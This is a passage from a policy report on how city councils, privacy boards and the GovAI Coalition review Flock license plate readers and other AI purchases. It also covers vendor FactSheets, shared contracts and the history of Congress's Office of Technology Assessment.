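Flock also runs a network in which it owns the cameras and subscribing agencies can search data from their own city and sometimes from other places, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). A council that approves cameras on its own streets may therefore be letting police elsewhere search the data they collect. A 2015 California law bars agencies from sharing plate data outside the state, but several news outlets have reported that some did so anyway. A speaker from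 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board on November 5 that sharing is Flock's default setting and that users have to restrict it themselves, according to the board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2025).

### Oakland overrules its commission

Flock cameras came to Oakland in 2024, when the California Highway Patrol had 480 installed in the city and on nearby highways and gave Oakland's police access. In 2025 the police asked for their own two-year contract. It would keep about 290 plate readers, add 40 video cameras that can turn and zoom, and let the police connect privately owned cameras to the system.

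Connecting private cameras required a new use policy, which brought the plan before the commission. In October it voted 4 to 2 to recommend that the council reject the policy (Briefly, *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*). One concern was that police in other states had searched Flock data to help US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

Two commissioners resigned in November, a week before a council committee took up the contract, according to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*. Brian Hofer, a former chair of the commission, then sued the city, alleging that the police had broken their own rules on blocking agencies outside California from the data. Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza told the committee the next day that the department had blocked those agencies since it began using the cameras.

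More than 100 people signed up to speak at the committee meeting, and most opposed the contract. The committee tied 2 to 2. Council watchers expected an amended plan to go back through the same committee, but another committee sent it straight to the full council. On December 16 the council approved the contract 7 to 1, Local News Matters reported.

The City of Oakland's *OPD Community Safety Cameras Policy And FLOCK Agreement*, the agenda item for the vote, asked members to adopt the use policy, award Flock up to $2,252,500 and waive competitive bidding. It mentioned no special conditions. Two council members, Charlene Wang and Rowena Brown, proposed those at the meeting:

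- Flock could not share data with federal agencies or with police outside the state (Kurrant, *Oakland Approves $2.25 Million Contract For Citywide AI Powered Cameras*).
- Independent auditors would check compliance. Local News Matters counts five audits over two years, while Particle News' *Oakland council approves two year Flock deal* describes them as quarterly, which would make eight.
- Any new data sharing would need two approvals, and the city would have to invite competing bids within 18 months, according to Particle News.

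Slides from the City of Berkeley (2026) add that Oakland's council approved a framework of financial penalties for data breaches.

The conditions on outside access address a concern the commission had raised. But immigrant groups, hundreds of residents and Hofer's lawsuit had raised it too, and the commission had advised the council to reject the policy, so it is hard to credit the commission for the conditions. Brown voted against the contract in committee, then voted for it after her amendments were added. If the commission's objections did lead to the conditions, they may also have made it easier for council members to approve the plan the commission opposed.

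The conditions may not have protected anyone yet. In August 2026 the Oakland Observer, a local writer who follows the council, told the Oakland Review of Books that the police had confirmed the contract was still unsigned. He guessed that the department was still using the cameras through its agreement with the Highway Patrol. Nobody had explained the delay, and the 40 new cameras had not appeared. Finding out whether advice changed a contract's terms requires checking that the city signed the contract, as well as reading the council's resolution.

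### What the commission did next

In June 2026 Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission reviewed the police department's annual report on the plate readers. According to the commission's draft minutes, it voted 5 to 0 to send the report to the council with a finding that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe. It also supported a policy change that lets police share plate data with two city offices that investigate illegal dumping.

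Only three of the seven commissioners from the previous September were still serving. The October vote was on an expansion and the June vote was on a report about existing cameras, so a commissioner could consistently have voted no in October and yes in June. Still, the change in membership probably mattered. Council members and the mayor appoint the commissioners, so a council that dislikes their advice can eventually get different advisers.

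Judging by the same minutes, the annual review can become routine. The commission unanimously passed six annual reports that evening, each with a finding that benefits outweighed costs. The minutes record no discussion of four of them. One covered live video transmitters. According to the commission's agenda, police had not used them in 2025, so the commission can't have learned much about their benefits.

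The commission's July agenda included a report on allegations that two intelligence-sharing networks had gained unlawful access to Flock data. If the allegations are true, the previous month's finding about civil liberties was wrong, and the commission could not check the police account before it voted.

### Reasons to overrule a board

Oakland council members had reasons to go ahead. Urquiza told them that plate reader data had led to 98 arrests and the recovery of 32 vehicles and 29 guns since July 2024. The department had 509 officers, and a study the council released that April had recommended 877. Tuan Ngo, a Vietnamese immigrant, said the cameras protected immigrant businesses from robbers and that nobody had been deported because of them. Councilmember Janani Ramachandran said, "I've been a skeptic (of Flock) but we really need this."

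Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) credits a coalition that included Chinatown business owners and the Oakland branch of the NAACP. The Bay Area Council, a business group that includes Flock, points out that homicides in Oakland had fallen 47 percent since 2023 and attributes part of the drop in crime to the cameras. Homicides fell in most large American cities over those years, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime. The arrest count is better evidence, but it doesn't show how many of the 98 people police would have caught without the cameras.

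The best argument for overruling a board is that residents elected the council. A privacy board looks mainly at one kind of harm, while council members also have to answer for robberies and the budget. A council has done its job if it reads the board's objections, decides that catching robbers matters more, and says so. That decision still leaves open who else can search the data. Oakland's council tried to address this with contract terms, which is reasonable as long as the contract exists and the audits take place.

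### San Diego's two votes in one evening

San Diego's version is the TRUST Ordinance. A decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras, and public opposition later ended the program, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the local advocacy group PANA republished.

On November 5, 2025, the city's Privacy Advisory Board voted unanimously to recommend that the council stop using the plate readers until the police made a set of changes. It also voted unanimously to recommend that the council approve the department's revised use policy if the police made changes to it. The advice was closer to a pause than a ban, and a council member who wanted to keep the cameras could cite the second vote.

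The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) stated that Flock and the police were not complying with the ordinance, and asked for four things:

1. Flock should state in writing that it had followed the use policy, shared no data beyond what the police had reported, and had no data breaches.
2. Someone qualified should regularly review Flock's security audits.
3. The police should summarize residents' complaints and respond to them.
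4. The police and the city's IT department should write down who is responsible for what.

The memo shows what volunteers with the right skills can add. Flock had supplied an audit report in the standard SOC 2 format, which can cover up to five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The board noticed that Flock's report left out privacy. Nobody at the city appeared to be reading these audits. The board also found that the city's agreement with Flock was only an addendum to its contract with the streetlight supplier, and recommended a separate agreement.

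The board also asked better questions about benefits. When the police reported that the readers had helped in 11 homicide cases, the board asked how many homicides the city had in a year. It didn't claim to know whether the system was worth having. The ordinance directs the board to consider that question every year, and the memo calls it the hardest part of the job because historical data is lacking.

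The board's request for a written statement from Flock also shows how limited the board's access was. The logs probably record activity only inside the police department's own section of Flock's cloud storage, so the board saw no practical way to check independently whether anyone else had got in. Flock could face legal consequences for a false statement, but the city would still be relying on the company's word. According to the memo, the problem is partly due to the city's lack of paid privacy staff.

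The council kept the system that December. In June 2026 a majority again voted to continue the contract. The board also did not review some purchases. The council had exempted some technologies from the ordinance in 2024, and the board did not see a 2026 contract for Flock Nova, the company's investigative software.

### Why San Diego switched the cameras off

Support for Flock license plate readers in San Diego fell sharply in the fall of 2026. Civil liberties lawyers sued the city in September. In October Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for Flock several times, opposed it, saying families feared that immigration authorities were using the cameras. McWhinney (2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*) counted a majority on his side. Eight days later a council committee voted to end the contract, but the full council still had to approve the decision and the mayor could veto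 it (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*).

On November 12 news broke that San Diego police had allegedly used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Councilmember Raul Campillo withdrew his support and demanded an audit. Mayor Todd Gloria, who had said in October that limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals", promised not to use his veto. On November 16 the council voted 7 to 0 to end the program. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a republished story by the public broadcaster KPBS, describes these events without crediting the board.

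The council followed its board's advice a year late and for different reasons. The four changes dealt mainly with Flock, paperwork and complaints, but the alleged misuse happened inside the police department, so a statement from Flock would not have prevented it. *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) links the decision to growing concern about privacy and abuse by police. The board had helped to document these concerns, as had residents, lawyers and reporters.

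The ordinance had more effect than the board's memo because it requires a yearly review in which the council can cancel or change its approval of a technology. The 2026 review was due in December, and the council president moved it to an earlier date.

The board did have one earlier effect on what council members read. In its memo, the board thanks the police for rewriting their annual report on the readers as it had recommended. The rewritten report gave the council a fuller account before the December 2025 vote, the first level of effect, but it didn't change the outcome.

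### San Francisco uses city employees

San Francisco has no citizen board. Its Privacy and Surveillance Advisory Board is made up of city employees from the technology department, the airport, the open data office and elsewhere in the government. They may know more about software than volunteers do, but when one of their departments is the buyer, the board fails the test on who chooses the adviser.

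The Controller's Office audited the ordinance in October 2025. By August 2024 the city had approved 53 use policies, but 31 technologies already in use in 2019 still had no policy. Their deadline was December 2019. The police owned 22 of the 31, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. The committee that runs the process had one full-time employee for this work and no extra money, and the pandemic also caused delays.

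Nobody had the job of checking compliance. Departments reported their own emergency uses and investigated complaints against themselves. The police filed two of their six emergency reports late, one of them by 45 days. Some annual reports were nearly empty; in one, the Fire Department wrote only that it had used its drones "according to policy". The auditors examined one technology in each of a dozen or so departments, and didn't pick them at random, so the audit can't show how common such reports are.

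Voters had also weakened the law in March 2024 by passing a ballot measure that lets police install public cameras with only the chief's approval and try out a new technology for a year before proposing a policy. The district attorney and the sheriff had already exempted 48 technologies between them with letters saying that disclosure would obstruct their work. Police need a policy to use a GPS tracker, but the sheriff does not.

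The auditors' main recommendation was to match the amount of review to the risk. San Francisco puts a device that anonymously counts park visitors through the same process as a drone capable of facial recognition. The supervisors, the city's council members, disagreed, saying that staff already took a risk-based approach in practice. They also said that staff currently treat every surveillance technology as having risk.

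### San José reviews by risk

San José, which also leads the GovAI Coalition of governments, decides how much review each proposed use gets based on its purpose, the sensitivity of the data, and whether people know about it and agree to it.

| Risk | What the department must do | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Complete the risk assessment | Privacy office |
| Middle | Write a use plan, post it for public comment, report every year | Privacy office |
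| High | All of that, plus meetings with residents and a fuller privacy review | Privacy office, after review by the city manager and council |

The city had four full-time employees and one part-time employee working on privacy and AI. For 2023 they checked the police department's access logs and the accuracy of its plate readers and gunshot detection. Their report on gunshot detection classed 172 of 270 alerts (64 percent) as correct and 51 (19 percent) as false. It also shows that 42 of the 51 false alerts came before July 8 and nine after, so a council member could see an improvement. San Francisco's equivalent report gave only the number of alerts.

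San José's 64 percent isn't comparable with Durham's results, because the audit doesn't explain how San José decides that an alert was correct. The privacy office is part of the city government, so it has better access but less independence than a citizen board. Its review hasn't settled whether the city should keep these records at all. In November 2025 the EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union sued San José, alleging that its use of Flock cameras violates residents' right to privacy.

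San Francisco's contract with Flock for plate readers comes up for renewal in February 2027, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026). The city announced tighter rules in the fall of 2026, but *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* (Sturm, 2026) reports that similar existing laws had failed to prevent questionable searches. The EFF objected to the city keeping the cameras at all (Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid, 2026, *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards*). The police already have an approved policy for plate readers, and the problem is whether anyone checks that they follow it.

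### Mountain View and Berkeley

Officials in Mountain View, a city near San José, voted to end their contract after an audit of that kind found that federal agencies had been able to access the city's camera data without the police department's knowledge. The audit gave them evidence of an existing problem rather than a prediction. Oakland's commission and San Diego's board were warning about the same danger, but neither could inspect the system.

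The clearest case of a council acting on a citizen board's advice is in Berkeley, where the Police Accountability Board oversees the police and also comments on surveillance technology. In March 2026 the board sent the council letters on Flock, police drones and video cameras (Berkeley Police Accountability Board, 2026). In the Flock letter, it objected to the company's data-sharing practices, its relationships with federal agencies and the safeguards in the proposed contract. It also pointed out that several surveillance products from one company can add up to a much larger system.

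Council members responded with six amendments to the contract. Their proposal says the amendments were made "in light of the PAB's recommendations" and of concerns that residents had voiced at a community meeting (Berkeley City Council, 2026). This is the written link between advice and contract terms that is missing in Oakland. According to the police department's slides, Flock had already accepted every change the city attorney asked for, and the department supported further terms. Flock would probably accept more changes in other cities too if their councils asked.

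On May 7 the Berkeley City Council considered several Flock items. One would have renewed the plate readers for two years at up to $330,000, with an option for two more, and another would have added Flock Nova for up to $75,000 (Berkeley City Council, *Annotated Agenda* (2026)). The council adopted use policies for drones and video cameras but delayed the full agreement with Flock, and extended the plate readers only while the city invited new bids (Citizen Portal, *Berkeley adopts surveillance use policies, delays full Flock contract* (2026)).

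Berkeley's board reached the second level of effect, since its letter shaped the terms that council members proposed. It may also have contributed to the third, because the council did not sign the agreement the police wanted, though residents were making the same case. The letter arrived while members could still amend the contract, and it criticized specific safeguards that a lawyer could rewrite. Oakland's commission, by contrast, advised its council to reject a policy that a majority wanted.

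## Can governments pool their expertise?

Volunteers, council members, police and the city attorney worked on Berkeley's amendments to its contract for Flock cameras. Another city buying the same cameras could copy the amendments in an afternoon if someone there knew about them.

Sharing technical reviews should save money. Suppose a proper review of one product costs $60,000. A town that pays $20,000 a year for the product would not buy the review, but a hundred towns could split it for $600 each. A group also has more bargaining power. A vendor can afford to lose one town that asks awkward questions, but probably not a hundred towns that refuse to buy until they get answers.

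One review of what data a company stores can serve every government that buys the product, because the answer is the same everywhere. But how well a product works can vary by place, as the gunshot detection studies in Durham and Fayetteville suggested. Each town also has a reason to let the others pay for a review, because it can read the finished one for free.

### The GovAI Coalition

The best-known American attempt at pooling expertise is the GovAI Coalition. According to its *Government AI Coalition*, staff in San José, California, asked vendors in 2023 about privacy and their use of data, and found them hesitant to reply. Employees of other governments had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies joined the first meeting that November. The coalition summed up its argument as "Together we have leverage" in slides it showed members in December.

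By April 2026 the GovAI Coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 public agencies in several countries. Membership is free, according to *EP45 GovAI Coalition*, a page from the city managers' association ICMA, so the total is a better measure of interest than of commitment.

Volunteers from the member agencies and a five-person team in San José wrote the first set of documents in four months. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes them:

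- The **AI policy** is a template that staff take to their council for approval. A manual explains how to carry it out.
- The **incident response plan** covers what to do if, for example, a system leaks confidential information.
- The **AI FactSheet** is the form of 23 open questions for vendors.
- The **vendor agreement** is a set of ten provisions that a city attaches to a contract. They cover subjects such as performance, bias, human oversight and auditing, and they require the vendor to complete a FactSheet and keep it up to date.
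- The **vendor registry** collects completed FactSheets so that staff can compare products and tell each other how a vendor behaved.
- The **use case template** is for recording what an agency tried, what worked and what went wrong.

The vendor agreement has the most force because it legally binds any vendor that signs it. A town whose lawyer has never seen an AI contract can start from language that larger cities helped write. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists the agreement alongside model clauses from the European Union and the Australian government, and warns that unrealistic demands can drag out a negotiation or end it. The agreement doesn't help a city that piggybacks on another government's contract if that contract leaves it out.

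The coalition aimed for 100 agencies to adopt policies or practices based on its templates by March 2025. In slides from August 2025, it reported that members had written AI policies from the templates but gave no number (GovAI Coalition, 2025). The slides also don't include a count of contracts that use the vendor agreement.

### Vendors as members

More than 50 companies take part in the coalition. They usually have to submit a FactSheet to join, and they can't vote for the board or sit on it. The GovAI Coalition's *Committees & Working Groups* lists a procurement committee that admits only governments and civil society groups, and an industry relations committee that works with vendors. A third committee hosts demonstrations that a public agency and a company present together.

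The GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition* says vendors must stay out of activities that may involve procurement because taking part could disqualify them from bidding later. The stated reason is to protect the vendors' own interests, but the rule also keeps them away while buyers share information.

The joint demonstrations resemble the ZeroEyes session in Kansas, except that a government employee who has used the product is also in the room. That employee can describe what broke, especially if colleagues call them after the vendor has left. But an agency that agrees to appear beside a company is probably satisfied with its product.

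### What vendors write on the FactSheet

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from government for 60 to 90 minutes each. Two researchers scored the FactSheets from 1 to 3 on four subjects, using a scoring guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether the disclosures were accurate.

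Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. They did worse on training data, where 22 forms got the lowest score and 10 the middle one. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". Another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they were. Vendors with middle scores usually named the type of data, such as old project files from city permitting departments, but rarely said which cities had supplied it.

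Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results. Most of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test behind it, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare two products. One vendor cited a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report, which would interest a budget office but doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

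The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition puts completed forms in a searchable registry, where a form may be the first thing a customer reads about a product. One vendor from a tiny company wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors also worried that competitors could get their answers through public records requests, and one would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Some had nothing to disclose, since a company that builds its product on another firm's model, such as GPT-4, may never have seen that model's training data.

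Some buyers cared little about the missing details. A finance specialist in a small city didn't care about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem. Others wanted much more information, particularly about training data and bias, but vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies might lack the expertise to interpret it.

The coalition reviews FactSheets mainly for completeness and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate or meaningful. A vendor can therefore pass with vague answers in all 23 boxes.

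Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not base any quality certification on the FactSheet forms alone. They see the forms as a way to start a conversation. One vendor, for instance, wrote that it managed bias through a mandatory human review. An official who reads that can ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the software. This is sensible advice for a city with staff to follow up with vendors, but it helps a small town less, since it joined the coalition to avoid questioning vendors alone.

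The researchers volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which got them candid interviews but also gave them a stake in the coalition. Their sample includes only vendors that chose to fill in the form. Those companies are probably more open than average, though a vendor that skipped the form may have told its customers more in private. The coalition aimed to have 200 FactSheets in its registry by March 2025, but its slides that August listed just over 50.

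### One question, answered twice

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has a three-part question about performance, covering the measures used, the system's current scores on them, and how the user can monitor performance after installation. Both answers below are invented and concern the fraud software from the rent-assistance example.

**An empty answer:** "Our platform achieves 94 percent accuracy in internal testing. We monitor performance continuously to ensure fair and reliable outcomes."

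A useful answer would be, "We tested the software on 12,000 closed applications from three counties, none of which we had used in training. Investigators had found fraud in 240 of them. The software flagged 180 of those and missed 60. It also flagged 660 of the 11,760 honest applications, including 10 percent of those filed in Spanish and 4.5 percent of the rest. Each month the agency can download every flag and record what its investigators found."

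Both answers could describe the same product. In the useful answer, the software was right about 180 fraudulent applications and 11,100 honest ones, or 94 percent of the 12,000 total. But that answer also shows that only 180 of the 840 applications the software flagged, roughly one in five, were fraudulent, and that honest people who applied in Spanish were more than twice as likely as others to be flagged. In a city where half the applicants file in Spanish, the software would flag about 7 percent of honest families, compared with under 6 percent in the vendor's test.

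A vendor that gave a useful answer would probably lose sales, because a rival that gave an empty one would look better in the registry. The coalition could reduce this disadvantage by replacing the open question with boxes for the number of cases the vendor tested, how many it flagged, and how many of those flags were wrong. Its completeness check would then catch a vendor that left out its results, but not one that made them up. To catch made-up results, someone has to run the software on cases whose answers are already known, such as the city's closed files.

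### Security certification

Governments already share one kind of outside test. GovRAMP, a nonprofit called StateRAMP until 2025, certifies the security of cloud software for state and local governments. Its approach is based on a federal program, FedRAMP. The vendor hires an accredited outside assessor, who tests the product against a list of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. A city can then check whether a product is certified instead of running a full security review itself.

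The assessor gets access to the product, which a FactSheet doesn't provide. But the vendor picks and pays the assessor, so GovRAMP fails two of the four tests of independence. It still does better than a consultant the vendor hires privately, because the assessor has to follow a standard the vendor didn't write and could lose accreditation for careless work. The public can see which products are certified, but the detailed findings normally go only to governments.

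A security certificate can reassure a council that a gunshot detection company protects its recordings from hackers, but not that the software can tell a gunshot from a firework. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often treat security certificates such as SOC 2 as a sign that a vendor is well run, because no comparable scheme covers bias, model behavior or whether a product suits a particular use.

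Certifying an AI tool's accuracy would be harder than certifying its security. Two cities want much the same protection from hackers, so one list of controls can serve both. But they may want different things from a fraud detector, and its error rate depends on the applicants, who differ from city to city. A shared certificate could establish that the vendor's figures came from a fair test, though each city would have to check the tool's accuracy on its own cases.

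### Shared contracts

Governments can share the work of buying through cooperative purchasing. The GovAI Coalition set up the *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* with Pavilion, a company that runs a search engine for government contracts. The hub gathers AI-related contracts that agencies can copy or piggyback on. Examples include a Texas state contract with the consulting firm Ernst & Young for AI products and services, a contract for automated curb management through the purchasing cooperative Sourcewell, and a contract with Kelly Services for temporary IT workers.

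The hub can spread expertise because Pavilion lets users read the original solicitation as well as the contract. A town that wants curb cameras can reuse the questions a larger buyer asked bidders. But if the larger buyer never asked for error rates, the documents won't contain them.

Shared contracts can also let a purchase bypass elected members, because city staff can often join one without inviting bids. Discounts may add to this effect. On December 4, 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* announced a statewide agreement that lets eligible state and local agencies use ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly platform fee per user and half off usage. That is a good price for a small city, but it also lets a department start with a bill far below the amount that requires a council vote, and the bill grows only as employees use the product more. A council that wants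 to keep track could require its own approval, or at least a notice, for any AI bought through a shared contract, whatever the price.

### Testing together

The most valuable thing for governments to share would be a test that they, as the buyers, run themselves. For facial recognition, for example, NIST runs companies' algorithms on its own images and publishes each company's error rates, which any police department can look up for free. Yet the state's auditors found that New York City's police had not reviewed those results. A shared test helps only if somebody at each agency is responsible for reading the results.

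NIST is a federal agency, not a group of buyers, but the GovAI Coalition has some of what such a group would need. Its 2025 slides list a guide to measuring AI systems and a collection of 26,900 translated phrases in 15 languages from nine agencies. The coalition offers the phrases so that translations will use government-approved terms, but a city could also use them to test a translation product before buying it. This would have helped the city whose translation tool did badly in its residents' Vietnamese dialect, if the collection included that dialect.

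To use the collection as a test, the agencies would have to keep some of the phrases secret and replace them from time to time, which takes paid staff. San José posts the collection publicly, so a vendor could train on the phrases and score well without translating other text any better.

Agencies could also share how their purchases worked out. The coalition's 2024 guide described the registry as a place to do this, yet two years later Kuehnert and colleagues still list such sharing among the things the coalition could explore. Employees may hesitate to criticize a vendor in writing when the comment could become a public record and the city still depends on the vendor for support. San José's review of its gunshot detection system is a better model because it published counts of correct and false alerts rather than an opinion of the vendor.

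### Staff or elected members?

The coalition was set up mainly for government employees. Under its guide, procurement officers obtain the FactSheet, and the chief AI officer, or whoever reviews AI systems, reads it. The council's only task is to approve the AI policy. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a later template, requires a review of every new technology purchase that involves AI. So a council that adopts the policy votes once to have products reviewed, and may never see a review.

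The coalition's list of member agencies includes hundreds of cities, counties, water districts and transit systems. It also includes the office of one congressman, Eric Swalwell, but no state legislature. A brochure from e.Republic, which runs the coalition's annual summit, lists chief information officers first among the intended audience and elected officials much further down.

The San José council's dealings with the coalition have mostly concerned its funding and organization. When members voted in April 2026 on turning it into a nonprofit, Peter Ortiz raised concerns about bias and the loss of city jobs, according to Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*. The vote was on the coalition's legal form, so members had no particular product to assess for these risks.

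A city could easily involve its council more by putting the completed FactSheet in the agenda packet for any AI contract, with a page from staff on what the vendor left out. In the rent-assistance example, that page would need only two questions: how many honest families did the software flag, and who ran the test?

### Who pays now?

San José has paid for most of the coalition's work by lending it employees. In 2024 the council approved its first budget money specifically for AI, some of which supported the coalition (StateTech (2024)). It is odd for one city's taxpayers to fund a service for hundreds of other governments, and the arrangement is hard to sustain, since San José faced a $56 million deficit in 2026.

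On April 7, 2026, the council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. According to a city memo reported by San José Spotlight, other foundations were interested in giving money but reluctant while the coalition was government-backed. The Packard Foundation provided $150,000 for the change. Its grant record, *City of San Jose*, lists this as a 12-month grant made in 2025, so it can pay for setting up the organization but not for running it.

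The move was expected to take about nine months. Later in the year the coalition became a project of the Hopewell Fund, its fiscal sponsor (a nonprofit that manages money for a group without its own nonprofit status). Industry Insider — California's *GovAI Coalition Looks to Fill New Top Leadership Spot* reports that the coalition was looking for its first executive director. Government officials will still make up the board, but they will serve as individuals, and no city, including San José, will have a guaranteed seat.

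Besides grants, the coalition plans to raise money from paid events, training and private-sector sponsorships. The sponsorships put its independence at risk because the most likely sponsors are companies that sell AI to governments, and the coalition writes the questions those companies have to answer. Even if sponsors demanded nothing, the staff would know who paid for the summit when they decided whether to make vendors report error rates.

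Member dues would avoid this problem. If each of 900 agencies paid $500 a year, the coalition would collect $450,000, three times the Packard grant. But many agencies would probably leave, and the small towns that most need help might go first. Charging by population would be fairer. If the coalition does take vendors' money, it could spend it only on events, not on the FactSheet or the vendor agreement, and publish each sponsor's name and the amount.

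### What has changed so far

Councils that approve an AI policy based on the template have received the coalition's advice before a vote, which is the first level of effect. But the advice covers how the city should review AI in general, not whether to buy a particular product.

The evidence for changed terms is thinner and comes from staff. Some cities in the seven-city interview study borrowed FactSheet questions for their reviews, and Sacramento County uses the form, as its *AI FactSheet* shows. In the FactSheet study's best example, a privacy specialist in a large city described a vendor that felt safe enough to give an imperfect answer on its form. The conversation that followed let the city and the vendor keep improving the system. This arguably reaches the second level, but it rests on one employee's account, which doesn't mention a council.

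## Would a revived congressional technology office help states and cities?

The GovAI Coalition is still looking for money to run a service that hundreds of governments share. Congress had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), for more than two decades until it cut off the office's funding in 1995. In October 2026 five House members introduced a bill to bring the office back. It would serve Congress, but state legislators and council members could also read its public reports.

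### How the old office worked

Federal spending on research was climbing in the 1960s, and the congressional committees that oversaw it relied on expert witnesses from the executive branch, who would also be spending the money. *I Want My OTA* (2026), by Kate Kohn of the Federation of American Scientists, describes how two House members, Democrat Emilio Daddario of Connecticut and Republican Charles Mosher of Ohio, spent years building support for an alternative. Mosher complained that Congress was "outmanned and outgunned". A city council could have the same problem if it hears about an AI system only from the department buying it.

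Congress created the office by law in 1972. According to the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which Ralph Nader founded, the office's purpose was to help members identify the existing and probable effects of technology. A board of twelve members of Congress, split evenly by chamber and party, ran the office with advice from outside experts.

A study usually began when a committee chair asked for one and the board approved the request. The staff then set up a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. The report laid out options without recommending one. The committee got the full report, and all members of Congress got summaries.

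*Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) says the Office of Technology Assessment had nearly 150 scientists on staff at its peak and produced about 750 reports, typically 100 to 300 pages long. When it closed, the office cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's dollars, according to Transformer. At around 33 reports a year, the $22 million comes to roughly $670,000 a report, though it also paid for briefings and quick answers.

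### The lie detector study

Moran (2026) notes in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that the office studied subjects ranging from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. The polygraph study shows how a request could contribute to a law.

In 1983 the Reagan administration planned to give lie detector tests to more federal employees with access to secrets. The House Committee on Government Operations asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether the tests worked. OTA's staff reviewed the published research without running tests of their own. They reported that November that polygraphs had some support for investigating a specific crime, but that research had not established their validity for screening employees in general.

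The administration suspended the plan early in 1984 under pressure from Congress. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stops most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants. The report clearly reached members before that vote, but it is harder to say that it changed the result, because many members had disliked the tests before the study and the vote came five years after it. The law exempts government employers. A city's police department can still give applicants a polygraph test unless its state forbids it, so even after a successful federal study, that decision remained with states and cities.

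### Winning trust

The office took most of a decade to earn members' trust. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a New York Times columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Some board members had their own aides working inside it. In response, the board stepped back from hiring and choosing panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, prioritized staying out of party fights. In 1984 the office declined a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defense.

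That refusal is good evidence that the office was independent. Congress paid for the work, and neither companies nor federal agencies chose the staff. The office did less well on the other two tests. The law allowed but did not require it to publish its findings, and in cases like the polygraph study it depended on other people's research.

### Why did Congress close it?

The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is usually attributed to Newt Gingrich, who became speaker of the House after Republicans won control in the 1994 elections. Moran writes that Gingrich closed the office as part of his party's campaign program. Duffany quotes two journalists who say Gingrich "particularly despised the OTA" because it had cast doubt on some conservative ideas. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, told Duffany that its prominent work on missile defense had got it into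 trouble. But a week after Congress eliminated its funding in 1995, Morgan wrote that the office was small and got lost in a rush to cut government.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman argues, against the usual view, that the old congressional technology office closed because too few members ever used it. In her view, it had become credible and legitimate but never salient. Her argument is more persuasive because her organization supports the new bill and looks after the old office's archive, so it would have been easier for her to blame the House speaker for closing a good office.

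Both explanations for the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment can be right. Gingrich explains why it closed when it did, and weak demand explains why so few members fought for it. The office worked mainly for committee chairs, who in the House had been Democrats for 40 years, so most of the Republicans voting on its budget in 1995 had never been able to order a study. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, defended it, but he had sat on its board since 1987 and knew its work. Flanders closed its parliament's technology institute under similar conditions, after a project that attracted very few members of parliament.

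Lack of demand for reviving the office is still a problem. Congress could rebuild it at any time, but Kevin Kosar, who calls for independent brokers of technical advice, told Transformer that members don't seem to want to, and that voters tend to assume Congress already has too many staff.

### What the Government Accountability Office does instead

Congress has a partial replacement. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. By September 2025 the team had published close to 40 technology assessments, along with short explainers, including a two-page explainer on AI agents. It also looks for new technologies that could matter within ten years and advises members' staff. Its chief scientist told Duffany that the team can meet "almost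 any congressional S&T [science and technology] need".

The GAO team produced forty assessments in six years, or under seven a year, compared with about 33 reports a year from OTA. The comparison is rough, since the GAO team does other work too. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing". Grassley predicted in 1995 that the job would move to GAO and objected that it had the traditions of an auditor. At that time 4 percent of GAO's staff had doctorates, compared with 58 percent at OTA. GAO has since hired many more scientists, which weakens the part of his objection about expertise. The rest still holds, since no bipartisan board of members of Congress oversees GAO's technology work, so members have less of a stake in it.

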